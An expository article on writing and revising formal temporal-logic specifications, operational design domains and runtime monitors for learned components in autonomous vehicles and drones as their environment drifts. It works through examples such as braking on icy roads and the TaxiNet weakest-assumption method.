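# Revising formal specifications for learned systems when their operating environment changes

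## Formal specifications, learned components and drift

A formal specification is a precise statement, written in logic, of what a system must do and under which conditions. Engineers have long written specifications for microchips and device drivers, where a program can often prove that a design meets its specification or find a case in which it fails. For about a decade, researchers have tried to extend this practice to systems with a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. Examples include a network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images and a trained policy that flies a drone.

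The environment of a learned system keeps changing after engineers finish the specification. For example, road crews repaint lanes, or a fleet moves to a colder city. A lasting change like this is called drift, and it can make a specification false, impossible to meet or irrelevant. Someone then has to choose whether to change the component, restrict the conditions of use or rewrite the requirement.

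### What a specification adds to a test set

Developers usually evaluate a learned component by counting its mistakes on examples held back from training. Such a test covers only finitely many inputs, whereas a formal property can cover all possible inputs. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) gives the standard example, which requires every image within a small distance ε of a chosen image x* to receive the same label as x*. Nobody can test every such image, so a solver analyzes the network symbolically and either proves the property or returns an image that violates it.

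Another weakness of test sets matters more for drift. In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) pointed out that developers commonly split one pool of data into training and test sets. The two sets resemble each other, but it is unknown how either relates to the data the system will meet in operation. They proposed specifying the make-up of the test data first and treating it as the requirement. In their illustration, fine days make up 40 percent of the data and rainy nights 10 percent, and the network must recognise 90 percent of pedestrians by day and 85 percent by night. These figures are only averages, but they commit the developer to a claim about the world that later data can contradict.

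Nobody can write a full specification for a perception network, because nobody can write "is a pedestrian" as a formula over pixels. Xie and colleagues point out that a formula for stop signs would have to capture the position, shape and orientation of every possible stop sign, and that anyone who could write it would not need machine learning.

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) argued that verification needs a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property to check, and that learning makes all three harder to supply. The system may keep changing as new data arrives. The environment of a car in rush-hour traffic has more variables than anyone can list, and a model that allows other drivers to do anything at all produces many spurious bug reports. The property is hard to state for a recognition task, so they advised specifying the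 behaviour of the whole vehicle instead. For example, "keep a minimum distance from any object while moving" is easy to state and does not refer to the network.

That sentence is a system-level requirement, which means it concerns what must be true in the world. Engineers can work back from it to a component requirement, such as detecting a pedestrian at 40 metres, which one part must meet for the whole system to succeed. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) separates the controller and the vehicle's physics from the camera and the network, with only actual and estimated states passing between them. A requirement at that boundary can compare the estimated distance with the true one without mentioning pixels.

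Part of the recognition problem remains, because someone still has to measure the distance to "any object". Seshia and colleagues note that the requirement comes with a set of sensors for checking it. If the check relies on the same network that steers the car, it will also miss any pedestrian the network misses. Xie and colleagues suggest training a second network on different data and requiring the first to brake whenever the second detects a stop sign. The logic is then exact, but "stop sign" means whatever the second network accepts as one, and that network can also go out of date.

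### One formula, read aloud

Most requirements on vehicles and robots concern order and timing, so engineers write them in temporal logic, a family of logics for statements about time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes facts that are true or false at each step. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Ničković, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL), which describes real-valued signals in clock time. A formula in either logic is true or false of a trace, a recorded sequence of the states or signals of a system and its surroundings.

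One pattern covers a surprising share of practical requirements:

G ( A → F[a,b] B )

The formula G(A → F[a,b] B) means "always, if A then B within a to b seconds". G stands for "always", the arrow for "if … then", and F[a,b] for "at some moment between a and b seconds from now". If A is "a pedestrian is less than 30 metres ahead", B is "the brakes are on", a is 0 and b is 1, the formula requires the car to start braking within a second. Operators can also nest, so that a "throughout" condition sits inside a "within" condition. *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, a later overview by Maler and Ničković, contains a requirement that after a trigger a signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300.

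The 30 metres and the one second are choices, and an engineer may prefer to leave them open. *Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties* (Asarin, Donzé and colleagues, 2012) defined parametric STL for this purpose. It keeps the formula's structure but replaces some thresholds or deadlines with letters. In the braking rule, a larger b makes the formula easier to satisfy, while a larger distance in A makes it harder because more situations then call for braking.

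STL also defines robustness, the margin by which a signal satisfies or breaks a requirement. In *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023) calculate it for a drone that must always stay above 5 metres.

| Time | Altitude (m) | Margin over 5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | +1.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 5.5 | +0.5 |

The requirement must always hold, so its robustness is the smallest margin, −2.0. The negative sign means the flight violates the requirement, and the size of the number shows by how much. If the requirement were instead to rise above 5 metres at some point, its robustness would be the largest margin, +1.0, and the same flight would pass. The robustness of "if A then B" is the margin by which A fails or the margin by which B holds, whichever is larger.

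Because of this last rule, a good score can reflect a quiet environment as much as good behaviour. In *RTAMT*, a software library for checking STL, Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025) evaluate the requirement "if a request arrives, grant it within five time units" on a signal whose request never quite reaches the threshold. The robustness is +1, although the system has granted nothing and has not been tested. In another of their traces, a request does arrive and the grant falls 2 units short, but the robustness is only −1, because the smallest change that would satisfy the formula is to shrink the request until it no longer counts as one. They offer a variant of robustness that holds the inputs fixed and scores only the outputs.

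### Assumptions, guarantees and the tools built on them

Few systems can meet their requirements in all circumstances, so a specification usually has two parts. The assumptions describe how the environment will behave, and the guarantees describe what the system must do as long as the assumptions hold. Logically, the specification is an implication, assumptions → guarantees, so it is satisfied whenever the assumptions are false, no matter what the system does.

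In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) show what can go wrong when a specification is a plain implication, requiring its guarantees to hold only if its assumptions do. Suppose a program builds an air traffic controller from a specification that assumes fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When the 101st plane appears, the assumption is false, and a controller that stops serving every plane still satisfies the specification. Drift very often makes an assumption false in this way, without anyone noticing. A system can also benefit from making an assumption false itself, like a coach who promises a win if no player gets hurt and then injures a player. Bloem and colleagues want designs that do their best when assumptions fail, but the plain implication does not require this.

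A specification is realizable if some controller can satisfy it whatever the environment does within the assumptions. For example, a specification might require that a moving car never come within two metres of a pedestrian, while assuming nothing about pedestrians. It is unrealizable because a person can step off the kerb directly in front of the car, and no controller can then keep the required distance. Environment behaviour that defeats every possible controller is called a counterstrategy, whereas a counterexample is a single concrete trace that violates the specification or an assumption. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, observe that first drafts are often unrealizable and that missing assumptions are a common reason. They compute an additional assumption that restricts only the environment, and as little as possible. For the car,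 it might be that nobody enters the road closer to the car than its stopping distance. Adding this assumption makes the specification realizable, but it is a factual claim about pedestrians that may be false on the street outside a school.

A runtime monitor checks a system's trace against the specification as the system runs and reports violations. It can catch faults but does not prove that there are none. Its verdict can also come late. If a request must be granted within five seconds, the monitor may have to wait the full five seconds to determine whether it was. The software of Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore looks backward, checking whether there was a request five seconds ago and, if so, whether a grant has come since. Monitors can check assumptions as well as guarantees. Seshia and colleagues recommended choosing assumptions that can be monitored, even if they are stronger than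 the proof needs.

A shield goes further: it is a program, built from a specification, that replaces a learned policy's action when the action would break the specification. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a drone flying among buildings in a south-west wind. An algorithm starts from the squares of the map where the drone has crashed and works backwards, marking every square from which the wind could force a crash whatever the drone did. The shield then blocks any move that could end in a marked square. The guarantee depends on the model of the world used to build the shield, so a wind missing from the model can still carry the drone into a wall. Where no safe action exists, no shield exists either, and the practical solution the paper gives is to "lower the safety requirements, if possible". This is an example of weakening,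 which means changing a requirement so that it permits behaviour it used to forbid.

Regulators call some of these assumptions the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the stated conditions under which a system's maker intends people to use it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft rules required manufacturers to describe the ODD in terms of geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other road users the vehicle will meet. The draft also required manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service and investigate safety-relevant occurrences.

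### Four kinds of change

At least four different things can change, and they affect different parts of a specification. Kuwajima and colleagues treat "covariate shift", "distributional shift" and "concept drift" as names for one thing, a growing gap between the test data and the data encountered in operation. This grouping is too coarse for deciding what to revise.

The inputs may change. For example, a delivery robot trained over a summer meets its first snow, and people now appear in hoods against a white background. The distribution of inputs, P(x), has changed, but the right answer for a given input, P(y|x), has not. This affects the assumptions about operating conditions, including the ODD, and any component requirement that engineers established only for those conditions. The system-level requirement not to run into anyone stays the same.

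The relation between inputs and correct answers, P(y|x), may change. For example, if a city opens its bus lanes to private cars, the lanes look the same to the camera as before, but the correct answer to "may this car drive here?" is now yes. The formula "never drive in a forbidden lane" can stay as it is, but the meaning of "forbidden" and the component requirement that depends on it need revising. More pictures would help the robot in the snow, but here they would reinforce the mistake if they had the old labels.

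The dynamics of the environment may change, so that the same action has a different result. For example, if a council resurfaces a road with smoother stone, cars need more distance to stop on it. The 30 metres in the braking rule then comes from a stopping distance that no longer holds, even though the camera works and every label is correct. Such a change affects the assumptions about physics, the numbers engineers derived from them and the model inside any shield. Requirements that were compatible may also come into conflict. Chu and colleagues imagine a drone carrying an organ between hospitals when turbulence drains its battery. The drone must land once the charge falls below 10 percent, but it must also arrive on time. This would be drift if the route had become permanently windier, but a single rough flight hardly counts.

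Finally, people may change what they want from the system. Parents near a school, for example, may ask for cars to pass at 20 kilometres an hour instead of 30. The images, labels and physics stay the same, but the guarantee itself has to change. One proposal for the UN rules is harder to classify. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, records that while experts were reviewing the draft, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Formally, this would change a definition, as opening the bus lanes does. But a car in the bus lane still serves the old purpose of obeying the lane rules, whereas the proposal would extend to animals whatever the rules already require for other road users, and driving data cannot settle whether the rules should do that.

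A monitor reports the same violation whether the system has become less safe or its specification has become outdated. Suppose a car must brake within one second of a pedestrian coming within 30 metres, and in November a monitor with its own distance sensor begins to report a delay of 1.4 seconds. The camera may be slow to pick out dark coats at dusk, which puts people in more danger than before. Or the car may have new tyres that stop it in a shorter distance, so that braking later is harmless and the reason for the one-second limit no longer applies.

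Engineers traditionally respond to a violation by repairing the system. Asarin and colleagues address what they call the inverse problem, which is to find a specification that a given set of traces satisfies. For the drone that sank to 3 metres, their method would return a minimum altitude just under 3 metres. This correctly describes what the drone did but doesn't establish whether it should fly so low. When a monitor starts reporting violations, engineers therefore still have to determine whether the system has become worse or the specification has become wrong.

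## Deciding what has to change when a requirement fails

When a requirement fails, engineers need to know why it was included to tell whether the system has become worse or the specification is wrong. In the 1990s, the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed a way to record the reasons for each requirement. Zave recalls that they felt they couldn't write meaningful specifications until they understood basic issues such as what it means to refine a requirement.

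Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, distinguishes three statements. The requirement, R, is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the world. The environment assertion, E, states facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does. The specification, S, states what the machine must do at the points where it touches the world. They have to fit together like this:

E, S ⊢ R

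The symbol ⊢ means that anyone who knows E and S can deduce R without knowing anything else about the world. In a learned system, R is the system-level requirement, E is the set of assumptions, and S is the set of requirements on the network, the controller and the other parts.

In one of Jackson's examples, a sensor switches on when a rising lift car is 8.25 inches below a floor. The machine then cuts the motor, and the car coasts another 8 inches and stops almost level. Suppose the brake wears until the car coasts 11 inches. The car now stops nearly three inches too high, although the machine has done exactly what S specifies. E and S together guarantee R, so if R is violated, E or S must be false, and engineers can check each separately. Here E is false because it assumes that the car coasts 8 inches.

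Drift normally makes E false. Jackson notes that the new system can itself cause the change, because once it is running, people alter their habits and traffic patterns in ways that are very hard to predict. According to van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, assumptions tend to be the more volatile statements, and when one stops being valid, the specifications that depend on it must change too. He adds that people can negotiate or weaken a statement of what they want, but not a statement of fact. This suggests that engineers should first correct E, then derive S again from the corrected E and the existing R, and change R only if people decide they want something else.

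Van Lamsweerde gives the example of a car that releases its handbrake when the motor speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. On a hot day the air conditioning also speeds up the motor, so the brake may come off when the driver doesn't want to start. The requirement that the brake come off exactly when the driver wants to start can stay, but the car needs another way to meet it, such as ignoring the air conditioning or giving the driver a release button. To find such cases in advance, he recommends negating each doubtful assumption and looking for circumstances that would make the negation true, refining them until an expert can judge how likely they are.

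### A car on an icy road

Suppose the system-level requirement is that a car must stop before it reaches a pedestrian standing in its lane. The car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and starts braking 0.5 seconds after its network detects the pedestrian. Its stopping distance is

d = v·t + v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time, μ the friction between tyres and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². On a dry road with friction 0.7, the car covers 7.5 metres before braking and 16.4 metres while braking, 23.9 metres in all. The component requirement is therefore to detect pedestrians at 23.9 metres or more. The network detects them at 35 metres, so it passes with 11 metres to spare.

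Then the fleet moves to a city where winter friction falls to 0.3. Braking now takes 38.2 metres and the whole stop 45.7 metres, so the network falls short by more than 10 metres. The network is no worse than before and still passes its old test, so a team that checks only the old component requirement will not notice the problem until a car hits someone.

The team has at least four possible responses.

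| Response | What changes | Result at friction 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the network to detect at 45.7 m | The component | The car stops in time |
| Cap the speed at about 13 m/s | The controller | The car stops in time |
| Exclude icy roads from the ODD | The conditions of use | The car should not be there |
| Lower the detection requirement to 35 m | The requirement only | The car hits the pedestrian at about 7.9 m/s |

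Retraining keeps both the requirement and the service, but it may not succeed. A person 45.7 metres away appears about a quarter smaller in the image than one 35 metres away, so the car may need a better camera as well as more data. Reacting faster would not be enough, because braking alone takes more than 35 metres.

Capping the speed is the obvious first step because it works with the car's existing network. The limit is slightly under 13 m/s, or about 47 km/h. The car must either recognise an icy road or stay under that limit all winter, and the calculation fails if the friction coefficient drops below 0.3.

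Excluding icy roads protects the assumption by restricting where the car drives. At 15 m/s, detection at 35 metres is sufficient down to a friction coefficient of about 0.42, so the ODD should exclude roads with less friction than that. Narrowing the ODD is a form of weakening, since the system's guarantees no longer apply on the excluded roads. The car also needs a plan for ice it encounters mid-trip.

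Lowering the detection requirement from 45.7 to 35 metres makes the test pass but doesn't change how the car behaves. The car still covers 7.5 metres before braking, which leaves 27.5 metres, so it reaches the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. A requirement of 35 metres would be good if the team had also capped the speed. A reviewer therefore can't judge the revision from the number alone and has to redo the derivation to see whether R still follows.

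### Deriving the requirement on a network automatically

In the braking example, one formula turns the system-level requirement into a detection distance. Most controllers respond to a stream of estimates, and an error that is harmless once can be dangerous if it occurs several times in a row, so the requirement has to cover whole sequences of outputs. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues use an algorithm to derive such a requirement, which they call the weakest assumption. It permits exactly the sequences of network outputs that keep the whole system safe.

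Their case study is TaxiNet, an experimental network that looks at pictures of a taxiway and estimates how far an aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it. The method works as follows:

1. Engineers model the controller and the aircraft's movement as machines with finitely many states. They check that the aircraft is safe when every estimate is correct, which exposes any faults that have nothing to do with the network.
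2. They then allow the estimates to take any value, however wrong. The algorithm adds an error state, which the model enters whenever the aircraft breaks a safety property.
3. Working backwards, the algorithm also marks as an error every state from which the aircraft could reach the error state before the network gives another estimate. At that point the network can no longer prevent the failure.
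4. The same sequence of outputs can sometimes lead to several different states. The algorithm merges these and treats the merged state as an error if any one of them is an error.
5. The algorithm puts no restriction on sequences that the system can never produce. Finally it deletes the error state and every step into it, and what remains is the weakest assumption.

Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that if the assumption can refer to both the true and the estimated position, the system is safe exactly when the camera and network satisfy the assumption. In the coarsest version, with three positions and three headings, the model of the controller and aircraft had 99 states and the assumption had 7. With 101 positions, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301. The computation for this larger version took about 82 seconds on a laptop.

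The result can be much more lenient than an accuracy test. Suppose the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the line and pointing further right. Three of the nine possible estimates in the coarse version are acceptable. One is correct, and the other two are harmless because they also make the controller turn left. Păsăreanu and colleagues extract rules of this kind from the assumption, and their industrial partner uses them to help work out requirements for the network.

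The assumption can also serve as a runtime monitor that stops the system when the network's outputs leave the permitted sequences. Since the true position is usually unknown during operation, the monitor uses a version of the assumption that refers only to estimates. This version must be stricter to keep the aircraft safe without the true position. In tests on a probabilistic model that used the network's error rates on 11,108 images, the monitored aircraft never broke either safety property. However, the probability that the monitor would stop the aircraft approached 1 as the run grew longer, although more slowly for a more accurate network. Many of these stops may have happened when the aircraft was in no danger.

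This method suits the problem of drift because the model of the aircraft's movement is an input to the algorithm. If a wet taxiway makes the aircraft respond differently, engineers can correct the model and run the computation again. This gives them a new assumption that the network must satisfy, while the limits of 8 metres and 35 degrees stay the same. If the new assumption is empty, no network can keep the aircraft safe through those outputs alone, and something else has to change. However, the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the algorithm cannot detect that the taxiway is wet.

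A change in lighting affects the network's errors but does not change the assumption. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91.25 percent of bright images but only 53.87 percent of dark ones. They point out that a contract of the kind just described cannot measure how safe the system is when the network violates it. They therefore record the network's errors separately for each condition, combine them with a model of the controller and aircraft, and calculate the probability of failure. These probabilities would help a team choose between retraining the network and taxiing only in daylight, but they cover only the conditions that an expert listed and collected images for.

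### Noticing that conditions have changed

A team can respond to ice only if it knows the road is icy, and testing the network by itself will not reveal that. As *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) argues, a learned component's effect on safety depends on the system around it and where that system operates, so a monitor has to observe the surroundings as well as the component's outputs.

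The simplest such monitor compares sensor readings with the limits in a written ODD. Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, built a tool that automatically translates a written ODD into a monitoring program. They caution that people can write conditions that no sensor can easily check, such as whether a road is cobblestone or concrete. Friction is also hard to check. A car can easily measure air temperature, but this is an unreliable guide to friction because a cold road may be dry.

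*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes flight tests of an ODD monitor. The team used a drone in place of an air taxi, with a network that was meant to detect people on the ground, represented by mannequins. The drone could fly at up to 100 metres, but the network's ODD covered only heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. The team based these limits on the training data and engineering judgement, then deliberately flew outside them on several of the twelve flights. Across 587 labelled images, the network found 51 percent of the mannequins, and 74 percent of its detections were correct. Within the ODD, those figures rose to 87 and 96 percent.

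The limits clearly separated better conditions from worse ones, but the network still missed about one mannequin in eight under conditions that the monitor classified as acceptable. An air taxi could not land safely with that miss rate. Torens and colleagues had also not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot.

Often nobody knows which limits to write. Practitioners interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) reported trouble finding suitable conditions to check, partly because it is unclear how a network's confidence relates to its correctness. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (2021), Torfah, Junges and colleagues instead learn the conditions from simulated failures. They run TaxiNet in a flight simulator while varying the time of day, the weather and the skid marks on the runway, and record when the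 aircraft strays from the centre line. A learning algorithm then looks for patterns that precede failure. For example, the aircraft may recover from a small patch of skid marks but leave the runway after a long one.

Such a monitor is usable outside the simulator because it relies only on information that the aircraft can observe reliably, which may mean ignoring the camera whose network is under suspicion. It also predicts failures a few steps ahead, which leaves time for a fallback such as handing over to a pilot. In *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, Torfah and Seshia (2022) refine monitors with counterexamples, which here are runs where a candidate monitor gives the wrong verdict. A monitor learned this way is still trained only on the kinds of trouble that the simulator can produce.

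A car on the road also has no correct answers against which to check its network. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) address this difficulty in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*. They added 25 combinations of haze and blur to 4,110 pictures of speed signs and measured how well an existing network read each set. Above 70 percent accuracy, the car could drive normally. Between 40 and 70 percent, it had to limit its speed, and below 40 percent it had to stop or hand over control. A second network learned to assign pictures to these three levels and was right 92 percent of the time. The result is promising, but the training and test pictures had the same artificial haze and blur, and real fog is less uniform.

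Shift detectors compare incoming data with the training data and raise an alarm when the difference is large, so they need no examples of failure. On their last flight, Torens and colleagues stuck three layers of adhesive tape over the camera lens to imitate a fault. Brightness, saturation and contrast looked much the same, but the measured share of edges in the image was at most 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 on the other flights. A detector that tracked edges could easily have caught the fault.

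### The case against detecting and abstaining

In *Monitor and Recover*, Lin and Lee (2025) propose monitoring safety directly and repairing the incoming data so that the network can continue. They object to the common plan of detecting a shift and then having the network abstain from making decisions, because many shifts do no harm. People learn to ignore a detector that keeps flagging harmless shifts, as hospital staff learn to ignore monitors that sound too often. Abstaining also leaves the system doing nothing, which is a poor outcome if no human is available to take over.

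*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that predicts where the vehicle and nearby objects will go, then calculates the robustness of a signal temporal logic (STL) safety formula on the predicted movement. It puts a range around that value and widens the range to compensate for prediction errors, which gives a probabilistic guarantee without any assumption about the data. Wide ranges cause false alarms, so the predictor also keeps learning from new data. In simulated driving, the monitor caught most violations in good time, even under distribution shift, but it was too slow to run in real time.

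The recovery half applies a sequence of corrections to an image, such as removing noise or adjusting contrast, to bring it closer to the training data. In tests on images altered by weather and corruption, these corrections restored part of the lost accuracy.

A safety monitor is a good complement to an ODD monitor, but it cannot replace one when the change is in the physics. Lin and Lee are right that novelty is a poor measure of danger, but on the icy road their alternative, a safety monitor, can predict the collision only after the network has detected the pedestrian at 35 metres. A car travelling at 15 m/s already needs 45.7 metres to stop. A cruder check on road temperature could have slowed the car long before. Correcting the images would not help, because nothing was wrong with them.

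### What measurements cannot settle

The car in the earlier example now brakes 1.4 seconds after a pedestrian comes within 30 metres, instead of within one second. The one-second limit is a component requirement derived from the system-level requirement that the car stop in time, so engineers can measure the road's friction to decide whether to change the car or the limit. At 12 m/s, a car that waits one second can stop in time if the friction coefficient is at least 0.41, but a car that waits 1.4 seconds needs 0.56. If they measure 0.6, they can relax the limit and still meet the system-level requirement. If they measure 0.45, the car is dangerous and they must fix it or slow it down. The measurement only helps if someone recorded what the one-second limit was for.

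Measurements of the system cannot establish whether the system-level requirement is still right. Jackson describes a requirement as expressing a wish and an environment assertion as expressing a known truth. Cars in two towns could produce identical logs, passing pedestrians at a distance of 1.5 metres, yet one town may be content with that while the other wants two metres. Complaints and surveys are evidence about what people want, but someone still has to decide how to weigh drivers' wishes against pedestrians'.

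Learned monitors depend on similar decisions. Vardal and colleagues' thresholds of 70 and 40 percent came from people's judgements about acceptable risk. If they had chosen 80 percent instead of 70, some unchanged pictures might have moved from "drive normally" to "slow down". They acknowledge that different thresholds could lead to more missed dangers or more false warnings, and that too many false warnings could lead someone to turn the monitor off.

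### Whether a written ODD describes the right conditions

Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, doubt that people can write a useful ODD for a network. People describe roads in terms of weather, markings and other road users, whereas a network processes arrays of numbers, and what is difficult for one may be easy for the other. One network labelled a piece of street art as a bus, an error that a list of weather conditions would not have predicted. Ryan and McDermid fear that a detailed ODD will create false confidence. They would rather probe the network to find out where it works, then protect the system where it doesn't, though they are unsure how feasible this is.

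The flight tests give their objection some support, but they also show that a written ODD can be useful even though it is incomplete. The tape over the lens violated no limit on height, speed or camera angle, and three of the four image measures the team had chosen with help from perception experts failed to reveal it. But simple limits written by people separated flights on which the network found most of the mannequins from flights on which it missed many.

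The weakest assumption avoids part of the problem because it restricts the network's outputs, so nobody has to list the inputs that might confuse it. But probing the network would not have revealed the danger on the icy road, because the network detected pedestrians at 35 metres in both summer and winter. The danger arose because the car needed more distance to stop on ice. An ODD has to ensure that the assumptions behind the whole system hold, including those about friction, which may not appear in any camera image.

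Ryan and McDermid also warn that each new version of a network may work under different conditions from the last. A retrained network that detects pedestrians at 45.7 metres could therefore have lost an ability that the old one had. The team would then have to repeat its safety analysis and perhaps change the design of the car.

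## What it means to weaken a requirement

Lowering the distance at which a car must detect pedestrians weakens its specification, and so does removing icy roads from its operational design domain (ODD). Engineers can check this by comparing the traces that the old and new versions allow.

### Comparing specifications by their traces

Write L(φ) for the set of all traces that satisfy a formula φ. A formula ψ is weaker than φ, and φ is stronger than ψ, if every trace that satisfies φ also satisfies ψ:

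L(φ) ⊆ L(ψ)

*Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening* (Andrew, Dennis et al., 2026) gives the example of a lift that must arrive within 30 seconds of a call. The rule "within 60 seconds" is weaker because any lift that meets the 30-second rule also meets the 60-second rule, but a lift that takes 45 seconds meets only the 60-second rule. Two formulas are equivalent if they allow exactly the same traces, even if they are written differently.

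Two formulas can also be incomparable, meaning each allows some trace the other forbids. Suppose a building manager wants to replace "within 30 seconds at all times" with "within 20 seconds during the day". A daytime call answered after 25 seconds breaks only the new rule, while a night call answered after 40 seconds breaks only the old one. Someone has to decide whether faster daytime service is worth losing the nighttime guarantee, because logic alone can't settle that. Revisions that tighten one number while loosening another usually produce incomparable formulas.

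The weakest formula in the ordering is "true", which every trace satisfies. Every system that fails its requirement therefore satisfies some weaker version of it, so finding such a version is not evidence that the system is acceptable.

Increasing a number in a rule can weaken or strengthen the rule, depending on where the number appears. A longer deadline weakens a rule, but a longer required duration strengthens it. If a ventilator must stay on for 120 minutes after a power failure, reducing the requirement to 90 minutes weakens it. Andrew and colleagues prove that weakening one part of a formula weakens the whole formula, provided the part is not under a negation. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the trigger A is under a negation, and weakening it strengthens the rule. This is why a larger distance in the trigger made the braking rule stricter.

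Increasing the time limit in an "until" formula always weakens it, as Andrew and colleagues prove. If a trace satisfies "A until B, within b seconds", it still satisfies the formula when b is larger. Chu and colleagues, who weaken drone requirements during flight, leave these limits alone because they reason that a larger b gives B more time but also requires A to hold for longer. However, A has to hold for longer only on traces that failed under the old limit.

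### Assumptions work in the opposite direction

A specification of the form assumptions → guarantees allows every trace that either breaks an assumption or meets the guarantees. Weakening a guarantee makes the specification weaker, meaning that it allows more traces. Strengthening an assumption also makes the specification weaker, because more traces then break the assumption. Weakening an assumption makes the specification stronger.

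For example, a manufacturer might promise that its lift arrives within 30 seconds as long as no more than six people are waiting. If the manufacturer changes six to four, the assumption is stronger and the promise is weaker, because a slow lift no longer counts as a failure when five or six people are waiting. If it changes six to ten, the assumption is weaker and the promise is stronger, because the lift must also arrive on time when seven to ten people are waiting. So "they weakened the specification" is ambiguous unless the writer says which part changed.

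This is why people who repair unrealizable specifications look for the weakest assumption that works. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019), in *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications*, describe a controller that grants a device access to a shared resource. The device can also clear the resource, which makes its data invalid. The controller must grant access to valid data infinitely often, which is impossible if the device never stops clearing. An existing repair method assumes both that the device keeps returning to moments when it is not clearing and that it never clears right after a moment when the data was invalid. The second assumption alone makes the specification realizable, and dropping the first extends the controller's guarantee to more devices.

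In a learned system, one part can rely on an assumption that another part has to guarantee. In the braking example, the controller assumes that the network detects pedestrians at a certain distance, and the network has to guarantee this. If engineers reduce that distance, they weaken both the network's guarantee and the controller's assumption, so the controller has to compensate, for instance by driving more slowly.

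### Seven ways for a requirement to lose force

A delivery robot might be required to slow to below 1 m/s within 2 seconds whenever a person is within 5 metres of it. There are at least seven ways to weaken this requirement.

| Change | Example | Does comparing the formulas reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Looser threshold | Below 1.5 m/s instead of 1 m/s | Yes |
| Longer deadline | Within 4 seconds instead of 2 | Yes |
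| Narrower trigger | A person within 3 metres instead of 5 | Yes |
| Lower required probability | In 99 percent of encounters instead of 99.9 | Only if the formula includes the probability |
| Added assumption or smaller ODD | Only in daylight | Only if the formula includes the condition |
| Redefined term | "Person" no longer covers people on scooters | No |
| Easier test distribution | Fewer night-time journeys in the test | No |

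The two conditional cases arise largely because people record parts of a requirement outside its formula. LTL and STL have no operator for probability, so a required success rate often goes into a test plan, and an ODD may be in another document. Someone who compares only the formulas will find them identical, even if the success rate or ODD has changed.

A redefinition is harder to catch because the formula contains only the name "person". If a detector determines what counts as a person, retraining the detector can change the requirement even though nobody has edited the specification.

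Making the test easier can weaken a requirement without changing the formula or the meaning of its terms. Suppose the robot meets the requirement in 90 percent of encounters by day and 60 percent by night, and the pass mark is 85 percent. If half the test encounters happen at night, the robot scores 75 percent and fails. If only a tenth do, it scores 87 percent and passes. Kuwajima and colleagues propose specifying the make-up of the test data, which would make this change visible because the test data would then be part of the requirement.

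Logical comparison works best on time limits. Andrew and colleagues examined 419 formal requirements from eight case studies, including a lung ventilator, an autonomous drone and an aircraft engine controller. They could weaken 124 by changing a time limit, nearly always by extending a deadline. None of the engine controller's 42 requirements could be weakened this way. Requirements that could not be weakened this way typically specified that something must always hold or must eventually happen, so they had no suitable number to change.

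Their program finds the strictest time limit that a model of a system can meet. A model checker searches the model for a run that exceeds the current limit. The program then extends the limit just enough to allow that run, and repeats the search until no violation remains. In one test, a foraging robot had to return to its base within 3 time units. The program found that no limit would work, because the model allowed the robot to alternate forever between scanning for food and moving towards it. The researchers added a battery that forces the robot home when its charge runs low, and the program then returned a limit of 20. The modelled robot can meet that limit, but whether the longer absence is acceptable depends on why the original limit was 3.

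### Requirements that nothing triggers

A requirement of the form "whenever A, then B" holds on every trace in which A never happens. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. For example, a robot that works in an empty warehouse satisfies the requirement "whenever a person is nearby, slow down" even if its brakes are broken, because no person is ever nearby.

Narrowing a trigger can produce the same result. Suppose the robot never comes closer than 60 centimetres to anyone, and a revision changes the trigger from 5 metres to 50 centimetres. The robot will then always pass, at any speed. Adding assumptions can also do this, since a specification that applies only in daylight doesn't constrain a robot that works at night.

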